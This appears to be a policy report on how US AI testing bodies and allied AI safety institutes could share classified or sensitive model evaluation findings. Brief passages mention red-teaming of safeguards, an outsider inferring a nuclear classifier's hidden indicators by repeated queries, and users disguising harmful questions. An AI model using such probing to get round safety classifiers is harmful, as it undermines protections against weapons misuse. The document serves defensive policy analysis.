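Without access, an ally's AI institute can still read the published trials, hire virologists and copy a design such as the Boston one, and many allied countries have defence laboratories that work with pathogens. But the ally would not know whether US agencies think a real group is close to succeeding, or which model would help that group most. A health ministry would want to know this before deciding which vaccines to stockpile, and a security service before deciding whom to watch. Britain, whose AI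 institute already employs former intelligence staff, could get some of this information from its own sources, but countries with smaller intelligence services would have more trouble.

A one-line American conclusion could also mislead an ally that received nothing else. Suppose the Boston trial had been secret and Washington had told its partners, accurately, that AI gave beginners no significant help in the laboratory. The partners would not have known that the finding rested on nine people who finished, that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, or that the group with AI was ahead at almost every step.

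## November 2024 to 2025: a network of AI institutes without a classified channel

On 20 November 2024, technical experts from nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco for the first session of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network gave allied institutes a regular place to ask Washington for more than a one-line conclusion about a model. However, the governments designed it for open scientific work, and none of its published texts explains how members could share classified information with each other.

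### Ten members with different security ties

The network grew out of a summit in Seoul six months earlier, where leaders agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. Germany and Italy signed it separately from the EU, but by the launch they took part only through the EU. The US secretaries of commerce and state confirmed Kenya as the last initial member in September, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

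The network's ten members do not match any existing group that shares classified information. They include every Five Eyes country except New Zealand, and four of them are in NATO. Japan, South Korea and Singapore each have a security agreement with the United States, as does the EU for its own institutions. Kenya is in neither NATO nor Five Eyes. Sharing classified information with all ten would therefore require several different agreements.

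The United States was the network's first chair. According to the 2024 launch fact sheet from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, the members agreed to work on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and inclusion and information sharing. Governments and charities committed more than $11 million, all for research on AI-generated content such as faked images. NIST also announced the TRAINS taskforce in the fact sheet, which has only American members.

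Shortly before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. They thought it more accurate to call it a gathering of separate bodies than a single body. A gathering with no staff or premises of its own cannot store a classified document or promise to protect it, so each member government would have to do both for itself.

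### Joint tests on public questions

The members' first joint test used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. CAISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute tested it in October and November 2024 on three benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, answers based on a supplied text, and performance in fourteen languages. Their experts met weekly. NIST acknowledged in its report on the exercise that two of the benchmarks were probably saturated. The members used them anyway because they wanted to learn how to run a test together and did not need new results.

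A second exercise followed in February 2025, and a third, the largest, tested AI agents in July. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants in the third from every member except the United States and does not explain the absence. Singapore led work on whether agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. UK AISI led the work on cyber attacks, running two models on two public benchmarks with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) presents the office's participation as evidence of its technical expertise.

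The participants were more interested in how to test agents than in how these particular models scored, and they found several ways a test can mislead. When AI models judged the agents' safety, they disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases for one model and 28% for the other. In the cyber work, agents ran into faults in the test software on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated their ability. But doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes.

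UK AISI repeated a lesson from the earlier exercises, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Members had to agree on settings, prompts and scoring before they could compare results, even on questions that all of them could read. An institute that receives the score from a classified test without the questions or settings has much less information for interpreting it. The joint exercises may therefore help allies indirectly, by teaching them what to ask about an American result.

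### A new name in December 2025

The network dropped the word "safety" from its name a year after its launch. Members met in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, hosted by CAISI, and confirmed the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI announced the change on Monday 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The British government published its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the next day, so some accounts date the change to 9 December. Britain also became the network's coordinator.

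The British government attributed the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The US government put more weight on national interest. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Neither government linked the name change to classified work.

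The members had still not agreed on how much to tell one another. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what evaluators should share as one of the unresolved questions from San Diego. The members agreed that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, but being open about methods can also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

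The network's members published their first guidance when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), was issued under the network's new initials, NAAIMES. It covers tests that software can grade and leaves out red-teaming, assessment by specialists and human uplift studies, the methods that reveal most about whether a model could help an attacker. Every page is marked OFFICIAL, which the British government uses for its routine business. Members could write and publish such guidance without using anyone's secrets.

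### What the founding texts say about secrets

The Seoul statement comes closest to setting a rule on sharing. Its signatories wrote that their cooperation may include sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate", and creating or exchanging evaluations and data sets. They did not define the "appropriate research security practices" they mentioned. The statement has no provision for classification levels, clearances or originator control, and describes the cooperation as based on openness, transparency and reciprocity.

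The mission statement that all ten members adopted in San Francisco goes slightly further. According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), the members committed to share research findings, results from domestic evaluations, approaches to interpreting tests and technical tools. That commitment, too, applies only "as appropriate", so a member can withhold a result without breaking it. The passages in the American fact sheet describe a forum for technical expertise and do not mention classified information.

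Neither text provides for classified exchange. Two members could still exchange secrets under their own security agreement, and they would have good reason to keep that quiet. But they would be relying on that agreement, and an American official could not cite membership of the network as authority to release a Secret finding.

Adan and her colleagues had suggested that the members develop secure protocols for sharing technical details, modeled on how the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, helps national financial intelligence units exchange information. They wanted tighter limits for national security tests, since these often involve classified information. They thought the methods for those tests might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence and have suitable secure facilities.

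### The US–UK memorandum of April 2024

Britain and the United States had a closer arrangement before the network existed. On 1 April 2024 the British technology secretary and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. The UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists five intentions for the two countries' institutes: to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on research, explore staff exchanges, and share information "across the breadth of their activities".

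The sharing clause ends with the words "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", which the minister also used in a statement to MPs (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). Sharing therefore remains subject to the Atomic Energy Act and the executive order on classification. The mention of contracts protects developers, because each institute tests unreleased models under agreements with the companies. If a developer's agreement with CAISI forbids disclosure to third parties, the memorandum does not entitle UK AISI to the results. Staff exchanges would face the same limits. A British researcher who spent six months at CAISI would still need a clearance and American approval to see a classified finding.

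The memorandum seems to have led to an exchange of unclassified results. UK AISI tested a nearly final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and passed the results to the American institute, according to Anthropic's account as quoted in a forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The two institutes then worked together to test an upgraded version before its release on 22 October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that they ran separate but complementary tests covering biology, cyber attacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards, and gave their findings to Anthropic before the release.

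CAISI published its biological findings. On multiple-choice research questions, the model scored about as well as comparable models and, in most cases, significantly below human experts. It did better when it could use bioinformatics software, at times beating the experts. UK AISI did not publish its biological findings. CAISI may well have seen them as a partner in the exercise, but there is no public record of this. In December 2024 the institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1. Each again ran its own tests, and according to NIST (2024), they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings.

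Neither exercise covered nuclear risk. NNSA planned to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the pilot it was running on a Top Secret system. So in the autumn of 2024, two groups of US government specialists were interested in the same family of models, and UK AISI had an agreement with only one of those groups. Other partners had even looser links. The EU and the United States had announced in April 2024 that the AI Office and CAISI would develop evaluation tools together, according to an Atlantic Council analysis of the Seoul statement.

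### Who at the institutes can hold a secret

An agreement between governments is of little use to an institute if none of its staff may read the material it receives. In the United States, access to Restricted Data usually requires a Q or L clearance from the Energy Department. A Q clearance can give access to Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data, while an L clearance covers Restricted Data only up to Confidential. A Top Secret clearance from the Commerce Department does not replace either, so a CAISI scientist could be cleared for very sensitive intelligence and still have no access to a transcript about nuclear weapon design.

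CAISI does recruit people for classified work. In a job notice for its chemical and biological security team, NIST listed a clearance for Sensitive Compartmented Information, intelligence that agencies restrict further because of how they obtained it. The person hired would design evaluations of AI models and share findings with partners across the US government. CAISI does not appear to have said how many of its staff hold such clearances, or whether any hold a Q clearance.

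Britain has three main levels of national security vetting. The Counter Terrorism Check is for people who work near sensitive sites or individuals, Security Check (SC) clearance allows regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV) allows frequent, unsupervised access to Top Secret. UK AISI tells applicants that the first two usually require at least two years of recent UK residence and that DV usually requires at least ten, though not every role requires vetting. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but other jobs are subject to the civil service's nationality rules.

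These rules make it easier for UK AISI to recruit good researchers from abroad than to give them access to classified information. An engineer who moves from Toronto to London to test models could start work long before she is eligible for SC. In one notice for a research post, UK AISI said it preferred candidates who could obtain SC and warned that the job might require DV. An institute that mixes vetted and unvetted staff on a team also has to keep its classified work in separate rooms and on separate computers, which slows collaboration.

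Japan's 2024 law on economic security information took effect in May 2025 and mainly protects information about critical infrastructure and supply chains. A finding that a model could help someone attack a power grid would fit easily, but a finding about a pathogen would fit less well. More sensitive secrets fall under a 2013 law that covers defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism, possibly including biological terrorism. It is not clear from public information whether Japan's AI institute employs anyone cleared under either law.

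A European Commission official who needs information classified EU Confidential or higher must first pass a background check by their own country's security authority, and the Commission then authorises access. Colleagues in the AI Office may therefore have passed checks by different governments. The office does not appear to publish how many staff in its safety unit are cleared.

Canada's AI institute, part of the industry ministry, has written more about who should receive test data than about its own clearances. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators withhold test data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the public, but would allow them to share it in limited cases, after careful vetting, with people who need to know. The institute does not explain who would do the vetting or to what standard. There seems to be even less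 public information about clearances for Kenya's AI testers, so it is hard for a foreign official to judge how Kenya would protect a finding.

### Three findings and five recipients

An invented case makes the combined effect of these rules easier to see. Suppose US agencies finish testing a frontier model and have three findings:

- a transcript in which weapons specialists have marked the model's answers about nuclear weapon design, which contains Restricted Data;
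- a report by the Department of Homeland Security, classified Secret, on the model's help with a biological problem;
- an unclassified summary, which the responsible agencies have approved for release to partners, saying that the biological test raised concerns.

The AI institutes of five network members ask for all three. The table lists the rule that decides each request. No US agency has published a decision on such a request, so the outcomes come from applying the rules, and "inference" marks the points where the rules leave room for doubt.

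| Recipient | Nuclear transcript | Secret biological report | Unclassified summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Possible under the 1958 agreement, if both governments determine that sharing serves a permitted purpose. Inference: the defence ministry would receive it, and UK AISI might not. | Possible under the 1961 security agreement, if US officials approve release and Britain confirms the readers' clearances. | The 2024 memorandum supports sharing, subject to law and contracts. |
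| Canada's institute | Section 144(c) of the Atomic Energy Act blocks weapon design data. | Possible under the executive order, if US officials approve release. Inference: defence scientists would probably receive it first. | The Seoul statement supports sharing "as appropriate". |
| Japan's institute | Section 144(c) blocks it. | Doubtful, because the 2007 agreement covers military information. Inference: a Homeland Security report would need separate terms. | The Seoul statement supports sharing "as appropriate". |
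| EU AI Office | Section 144 blocks it. Inference: the EU is neither a nation nor a regional defence organisation. | Possible under the 2007 EU–US agreement, if US officials approve release. Inference: the office's power over companies would make them cautious. | The Seoul statement supports sharing "as appropriate". |
| Kenya's institute | Section 144(c) blocks it. | Blocked unless Kenya and the United States have a security arrangement that covers it. The network does not supply one. | The network's mission statement supports sharing. Kenya did not sign the Seoul statement. |

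A closer relationship between the institutes would make almost no difference to who could receive the nuclear transcript. Canada is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners, but it has no weapons programme, so it is no more eligible for design data than Kenya. The British government is the only possible recipient, and even it might decide that nobody at UK AISI needed to see the transcript.

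Who can receive the biological report depends partly on which agency wrote it. Even if a Defense Department report reached Japan's defence ministry, the AI institute in Tokyo would still have to request it from the ministry, which would need American consent to share it. On paper, the EU is better placed than Japan to receive the Homeland Security report, although Japan is a treaty ally that hosts American troops.

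All five institutes can receive the summary, although a contract with the developer might prevent it from going to any of them. The summary may also be too vague for them to act on.

### Thurnherr's three tiers

Lara Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, has proposed a method for deciding what CAISI and UK AISI should share with the network. Someone who wants to share a piece of information first asks whether it would build trust, capacity or consensus among the members. If so, they ask whether it is proprietary or sensitive, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked. The answers place the information in one of three tiers.

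"No Brainers" are low-risk items that the institutes should share by default, such as evaluation software, standards for testing and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about how to set up an institute. The "Gray Area" covers information that the institutes should consider case by case, including preliminary research, detailed evaluation methods, forecasts of what future models will be able to do, and test results shared after a model's release. "High Trust" information should stay out of the network for now, although an institute might share it bilaterally with a trusted ally. This category includes test results from before a model's release, access to unreleased models, companies' trade secrets, and reports of cyber attacks on AI companies.

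Thurnherr expects several benefits from sharing. If institutes agree on methods, companies face fewer conflicting demands, and developers have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Institutes with early access to others' work can avoid repeating it, and smaller ones can contribute more. Sharing could also reassure countries without frontier developers that Britain and the United States take risks to others seriously. But she notes that institutes that all borrow the same methods may share the same mistakes.

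The proposal works well for the unclassified summary, and is sometimes stricter than the law. No secrecy statute would stop CAISI from sending an unclassified result to Kenya a week before a model's release, but Thurnherr would keep it out of the network because the developer could lose a commercial advantage. After the release, it would move to the middle tier. Considering timing makes sense for a company's secrets, which often lose value once a product is on sale.

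Waiting until the developer releases the model does not make the other two findings shareable, because Restricted Data stays secret after release, and so does a Secret report until somebody declassifies it. Thurnherr's framework does not cover classification law and assumes that the institute holding the information can decide whether to share it. In the nuclear and biological cases another agency decides, and for Restricted Data the decision is partly up to Congress. Her suggestion of bilateral sharing with trusted allies has the same problem, because even a trusted country can receive weapon design data only if it meets the conditions of the Act.

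Her method would fit those cases better if the institute first checked whether it has the authority to share the information. If it does not, it can ask the originator for consent or a sanitised summary, then apply the three tiers to whatever comes back. Thurnherr regards the framework as provisional and acknowledges that her categories are broad and that results on one topic may be much more sensitive than results on another.

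### The case for keeping secrets out of the network

Thurnherr's main worry about wider sharing is that leaks become more likely as more people hold the information. A leaked evaluation method could show an attacker how to get dangerous answers from a model, and a leaked result could point a hostile group towards an approach it had not considered promising. Leaking a classified biological finding could do more damage, because the report might also expose an intelligence source. The agency that produced the finding would bear that loss, while other governments would get most of the benefit from sharing.

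Companies' trust is a separate and pressing concern for CAISI and UK AISI, because both depend on voluntary access to unreleased models. Adan and her colleagues expect developers to be less willing to sign testing agreements if they know the results will be shared more widely. Neither they nor Thurnherr offer a case in which this has happened, so the argument rests on companies' incentives, which are strong enough to take seriously. A developer that learned nine foreign institutes knew its unreleased model's weaknesses could stop cooperating, and the institutes would then have no results to share. Thurnherr notes that the argument would be weaker if governments could compel companies to provide information.

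Members also differ in how well they protect information. Some have long experience with American secrets and others have very little, and Adan and her colleagues warned that additional members might have weaker cybersecurity. If the network shared secrets as a group, it would probably have to limit them to the level its least prepared member could handle, as the Pentagon does when it briefs several countries together. Members with strong protections would gain little from such a channel, and they might start to say less in ordinary meetings for fear of revealing secrets.

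Unequal protection of classified information is a good reason to avoid a channel for all ten members, but a weaker reason to have none between any of them. Britain already has a security agreement and vetted staff at its institute, and has run joint tests with CAISI, so few of the objections apply strongly to it. A smaller group would be politically difficult because the members founded the network partly to include countries without frontier developers. Kenya's experts contributed new tasks and a Kiswahili translation to the 2025 exercise, and might reasonably wonder what they gained if the most serious findings went only to Britain.

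The Canadian institute has suggested a compromise for information that is sensitive but not classified. Evaluators who discover how to defeat a model's safeguards could send the details securely to the developer and to trustworthy government bodies, such as the network's members. This would give all ten members a reason to improve their security, and none would need an American clearance. It would not help with the nuclear transcript or the biological report, because evaluators can choose recipients only for information they have the authority to share.

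## 2025 to 2026: passing on findings without the secrets behind them

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter that looks for worrying conversations about nuclear weapons in its users' chats. It built the filter from a list of warning signs that NNSA drew up after a year of red-teaming Anthropic's models on a classified system. The list is the clearest public example of a US agency turning secret testing into something that people outside the secrecy system could use. An allied AI institute that cannot receive a transcript of the tests might be able to use such a list. It might also learn something from a sanitised summary, a bare verdict, or a test that hides each side's secrets from the other.

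### How NNSA's findings reached the company

NNSA wrote its list of indicators to help distinguish conversations that might concern weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic does not state the list's classification level. The list was probably controlled but unclassified, since Anthropic used it to build part of a commercial product. Information in that category is not secret, but NNSA can still limit who receives it.

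Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, much like a spam filter. NNSA could not give the company its transcripts, and the company did not want to give NNSA its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate a larger set of harmful and benign prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the set through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. The agency checked whether each label was correct, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

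This let NNSA's specialists use what they knew without stating it. They judged whether a question was worrying, which does not require confirming whether an answer is correct. The "no comment" policy forbids that kind of confirmation. A "harmful" label on an innocent-looking prompt could still reveal some information by suggesting that its subject mattered, but NNSA could limit that risk by choosing its examples carefully.

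### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic published the results of its preliminary test as percentages:

| | Classifier flagged the prompt | Classifier did not flag the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Benign prompt | 0% | 100% |

Overall, 96.2% of the labels were correct. Anthropic did not say how many prompts were harmful, but the percentages allow an estimate. If *p* is the harmful share, then 0.948*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.962, which gives a *p* of about 0.73. A set of 315 prompts, with 85 benign and 230 harmful, 12 of which were missed, would fit the published figures.

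In real traffic, conversations about nuclear subjects are rare and almost all of them are presumably harmless, so the false-alarm rate matters much more than overall accuracy. A test with 85 benign prompts measures that rate poorly, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent conversations would still have about a 43% chance of flagging none of the 85. Among a million nuclear conversations, of which 100 were harmful, the same classifier would flag about 95 harmful conversations and 10,000 innocent ones.

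Anthropic saw a version of this problem when it began running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. While events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Software that summarises several flagged conversations together then correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice but published no error rates for real traffic. The rate of missed conversations would be especially hard to measure, because nobody knows how many harmful ones there were.

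Another limitation, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the invented prompts were clear examples of harmful or benign exchanges, whereas real conversations often fall in between. A determined user would probably disguise the purpose of a question or spread it over several conversations. The prompts also came from the same source as the indicators, so both could have the same gaps. If NNSA left out a warning sign because naming it would reveal a secret, the classifier might miss it and the test would not detect the omission.

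### Who received the indicators and the method

NNSA gave its indicators to one company, Anthropic, which then promised to share its "approach" with the Frontier Model Forum, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. Anthropic also said it was making "these resources" available to other leading developers, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. It is unclear whether the offer included the indicators. Anthropic described a blueprint for safeguards that other developers could build "in partnership with NNSA", which suggests that they would have to get the government's part from the government.

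Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the two press reports name a foreign government as a recipient of the indicators or the method, though one could have received them privately. The law probably would not have prevented this. If the list of indicators is unclassified, it is not Restricted Data, and the four routes in the Atomic Energy Act do not apply to it. NNSA could send it to an ally under whatever handling conditions it had set for Anthropic. Anthropic would presumably need NNSA's permission to do the same.

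UK AISI would be an obvious recipient, since it already tests Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with its government partners during critical phases of that work. Anthropic could let the institute try to defeat the nuclear classifier without showing it the list of indicators. But the institute could work out part of the list by submitting many conversations and noting which ones the classifier flagged, so NNSA would have reason to treat access to the classifier as partial disclosure.

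An ally could learn from the list which conversations American specialists think are worth watching, and could ask other developers to watch for them too. The ally could not conclude that Claude had given dangerous answers, because NNSA might have written the indicators as a precaution. It would also have to trust that the list was complete and up to date. Models improve and users change their methods, so a list written after tests of 2024 models would need regular revision.

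Those revisions depend on a relationship that an ally does not control. In early 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its military use. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports an NNSA spokesperson's statement that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. The statement did not mention the classifier. If the work had ended, an allied institute relying on the company for the indicators would have been left with a list that was going out of date.

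### Why the AI industry finds nuclear risk hard to assess

The Frontier Model Forum's own nuclear research avoided weapon design and concentrated on the theft of material and the sabotage of civilian sites. Even so, its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) describes a field in which companies have trouble getting started.

Secrecy is the most obvious reason. A developer cannot easily describe how a user might cause harm, test for that behaviour or decide what score should cause concern without information about security procedures, weaknesses at particular sites and likely attackers, and much of that information is sensitive or classified. NNSA's indicators partly solved this problem for Anthropic by identifying worrying conversations, but they did not include a test of how much help the model gave.

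The Forum also points out that dangerous knowledge is harder to isolate in nuclear security than in biology or chemistry. A biologist can often tell that a piece of technical advice would be harmful in the wrong hands. Facts about a nuclear site, however, may be harmless individually and matter only because of how that site is protected. A model might increase the risk by combining public facts about the site's layout, suppliers and staff. A filter that examines each question separately could miss this, which may be why Anthropic found it useful to review several conversations together.

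The Frontier Model Forum's experts were also uncertain which further measures were necessary and which industry should take them. Developers could remove certain information from a model's training data or add classifiers, while site operators and governments could publish less. Civilian nuclear operators have long been open with the public about safety, which carried less risk when people had to request documents and read them one by one. The Forum's update came five months after Anthropic's offer and mentions classifiers as one option, but does not report that any other member had adopted one. Because the Forum releases nuclear material only after expert review, the lack of a public report is weak evidence about whether any had.

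The Forum suggests that future work develop tests that use no sensitive or classified information. It argues that nuclear security experts can explain credible threats to developers without revealing the details, as NNSA did with its indicators. An allied government could copy this method for its own nuclear sites. Canada's nuclear regulator, for example, could list warning signs, and Canada's AI institute could turn them into invented prompts for the regulator to check. Neither would need American secrets, but the resulting test would cover the security of Canadian facilities and include little on weapon design.

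### Sanitised summaries

A sanitised summary is the most familiar way to pass on a secret finding. US agencies do not appear to have published one written for allied institutes about a classified AI test. The closest known example is the high-level guidance that NNSA gives Anthropic.

A useful summary would contain more than a conclusion. It could also cover how the specialists ran the test, including whether the model's safeguards were on, and whether the specialists disagreed. These details would help an ally understand why its own tests had given a different result. Most of them would reveal nothing about a weapon, although a developer might object to releasing some.

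An ally given only a summary would still depend on the judgment of whoever chose what to include. It could not tell whether an official had left out a serious doubt to protect a source or softened a sentence to avoid embarrassing a company. According to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, governments do not want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified US assessments. A summary gives them a little more to work with, but they still depend on the assessment behind it.

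Even an accurate summary of an unclassified test can be misreported. Axios first reported that Anthropic's classifier had labelled benign conversations as harmful in 5.2% of cases, but later corrected the story because the classifier had instead labelled harmful conversations as benign. A government relying on the first version would have worried about innocent scientists coming under suspicion. Readers could check the claim against Anthropic's published figures, but officials who receive a summary of a secret report usually have nothing to check it against.

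### Verdicts above or below a threshold

An agency can reveal even less by announcing only whether a model's result was above or below a threshold. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains its method using the "Millionaire's Problem" from cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each enters a balance into a program they have both inspected, which reports only who has more money and then deletes the figures. In a model test, the two numbers would be the model's score and the level at which officials become concerned.

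The verdict reveals little about the score only if the agency limits the questions it answers. Suppose the score is a whole number from 0 to 100 and an ally may ask whether the score is above any value the ally chooses. The ally can find the exact score with at most seven questions by halving the remaining range each time. The agency would therefore have to fix the threshold in advance and give one answer. Even a single "above" could be too sensitive to release, because it identifies a dangerous product.

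Developers already publish verdicts of this kind under their safety policies. The same model can get a different verdict if the developer changes its threshold. For example, after Anthropic lowered its threshold for critical failures in laboratory protocols, a model whose users averaged three such failures would no longer have raised concern.

An ally that had helped to choose the threshold could act on the verdict, for example by keeping a model off government computers or asking the developer for stronger safeguards. But it would have to trust the questions, the grading and the agency's promise to apply the same standard to the next model. It also could not tell whether a model had barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it.

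A list of indicators helps people guard against misuse, so it would probably be more useful than a verdict to an ally trying to improve a developer's safeguards. But the list doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. A verdict may do so, and would be more useful to an ally deciding whether to buy the model, even if it doesn't help anyone guard against the danger.

### Sealed testing

Sealed testing, which its creators call double-blind evaluation, protects both the evaluator's questions and the developer's model. Normally the developer receives the questions, which can then leak into a model's training. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of 31 models. The developer can instead hand over a copy of the model, as Anthropic did for NNSA's pilot, but few developers would do this for a foreign institute.

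The method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer in which the chips encrypt everything held in memory. The chip maker builds a secret number into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. It also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. A sealed test then takes place in several steps:

1. One party starts an enclave, usually on a cloud company's computers, and the chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software running there.
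2. Each party compares the fingerprint with the software it agreed to, and continues only if they match.
3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each party reviews and approves the other's code. A party may black out portions of its code if software confirms that they contain only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
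5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party the two have agreed on.

Britain was involved as early as 2024, when Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues tried the method with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, a small, publicly available model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. The process took about 28 minutes on a call, including only 71 seconds of computing. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing what to run, and found that they had to deal with too much technical detail. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot did not protect any real confidential material.

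According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper on independent checks of AI companies, the method still needed "significant efficiency improvements" before it could work for frontier models. On 27 March CAISI announced a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's notice, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), gives national security as one reason why data, models or tests might have to stay confidential. However, the only uses it names are measuring effects on jobs and productivity, and it reports plans, not results. The notice does not commit CAISI to using the method with other countries' institutes.

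The first pilots with real secrets on both sides followed that summer. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. AVERI, an AI-auditing non-profit, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, some about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's AI institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The outsiders did not see the model's weights, and Google did not see the prompts or the responses.

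Google calls the model "frontier class", but it fitted on a single graphics chip. The largest models would need many connected enclaves, which Trask and colleagues describe as future work. A larger cluster also gives an observer more chances to learn about the model from the timing of messages between chips.

### What an ally would still have to trust

A secure enclave protects its contents as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together to break in. In the Google pilots, Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer, from which the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts. Google's services also signed and verified the report identifying the software that was running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. Outsiders could not inspect all the code that ran the model or independently rebuild the enclave's operating system.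 AVERI knew that some code could not be inspected and accepted the arrangement, but an intelligence service with secret questions might well refuse.

The evaluators also had to trust Google to load the model it sells, since they could not inspect it. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists identifying a model from its behaviour as a research priority, and warns that researchers do not yet understand the limits of such techniques well.

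An allied institute would find the method most useful for asking its own questions. It could test an American company's model on a problem that worries its security services without revealing the problem to the company. Because it would know the questions and read the answers, it could draw much firmer conclusions than from somebody else's verdict. To depend less on the developer, it could insist on using a cloud company from a third country, if one had suitable chips.

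A sealed test could also let an ally see how a model scored on American questions. If NNSA and the developer agreed, the enclave could send UK AISI only a total or a verdict. The institute could check that the agreed program had produced the result instead of relying on an official's account, but it could not judge whether the questions were good.

Encryption does not change the classification rules, though. NNSA would still need approval to put Restricted Data into an enclave, and people would still have to read and grade the answers, as AVERI's own staff did in its pilot. In a test of nuclear risk, the graders would need the same clearances as if they were working in NNSA's own building.

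## 2026: US testing moves towards the security agencies

An allied institute that wants an American verdict, a list of indicators or a sealed test needs to know which US agency to ask. For unclassified tests, that agency had been CAISI since 2024. Between May and November 2026, the Trump administration gave the NSA the leading role in judging models' cyber capabilities, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and cancelled the 2024 memorandum that had assigned responsibility for nuclear and biological testing.

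### The May agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails.

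CAISI also said that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", and that evaluators from across the government could take part through the TRAINS taskforce. Agreements like these could let cleared specialists from several agencies test a model without each agency having to negotiate its own access, the way NNSA had to in 2024. CAISI did not say in the announcement who would run the classified tests or which risks they would cover.

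Under the agreements, CAISI would see models from more companies but might be able to tell foreign institutes less about them. Results from a classified environment fall under the rules for disclosing classified information. Sharing unclassified results depends on CAISI's contracts with the companies, and CAISI did not say whether the renegotiated contracts allow it to pass results to foreign partners.

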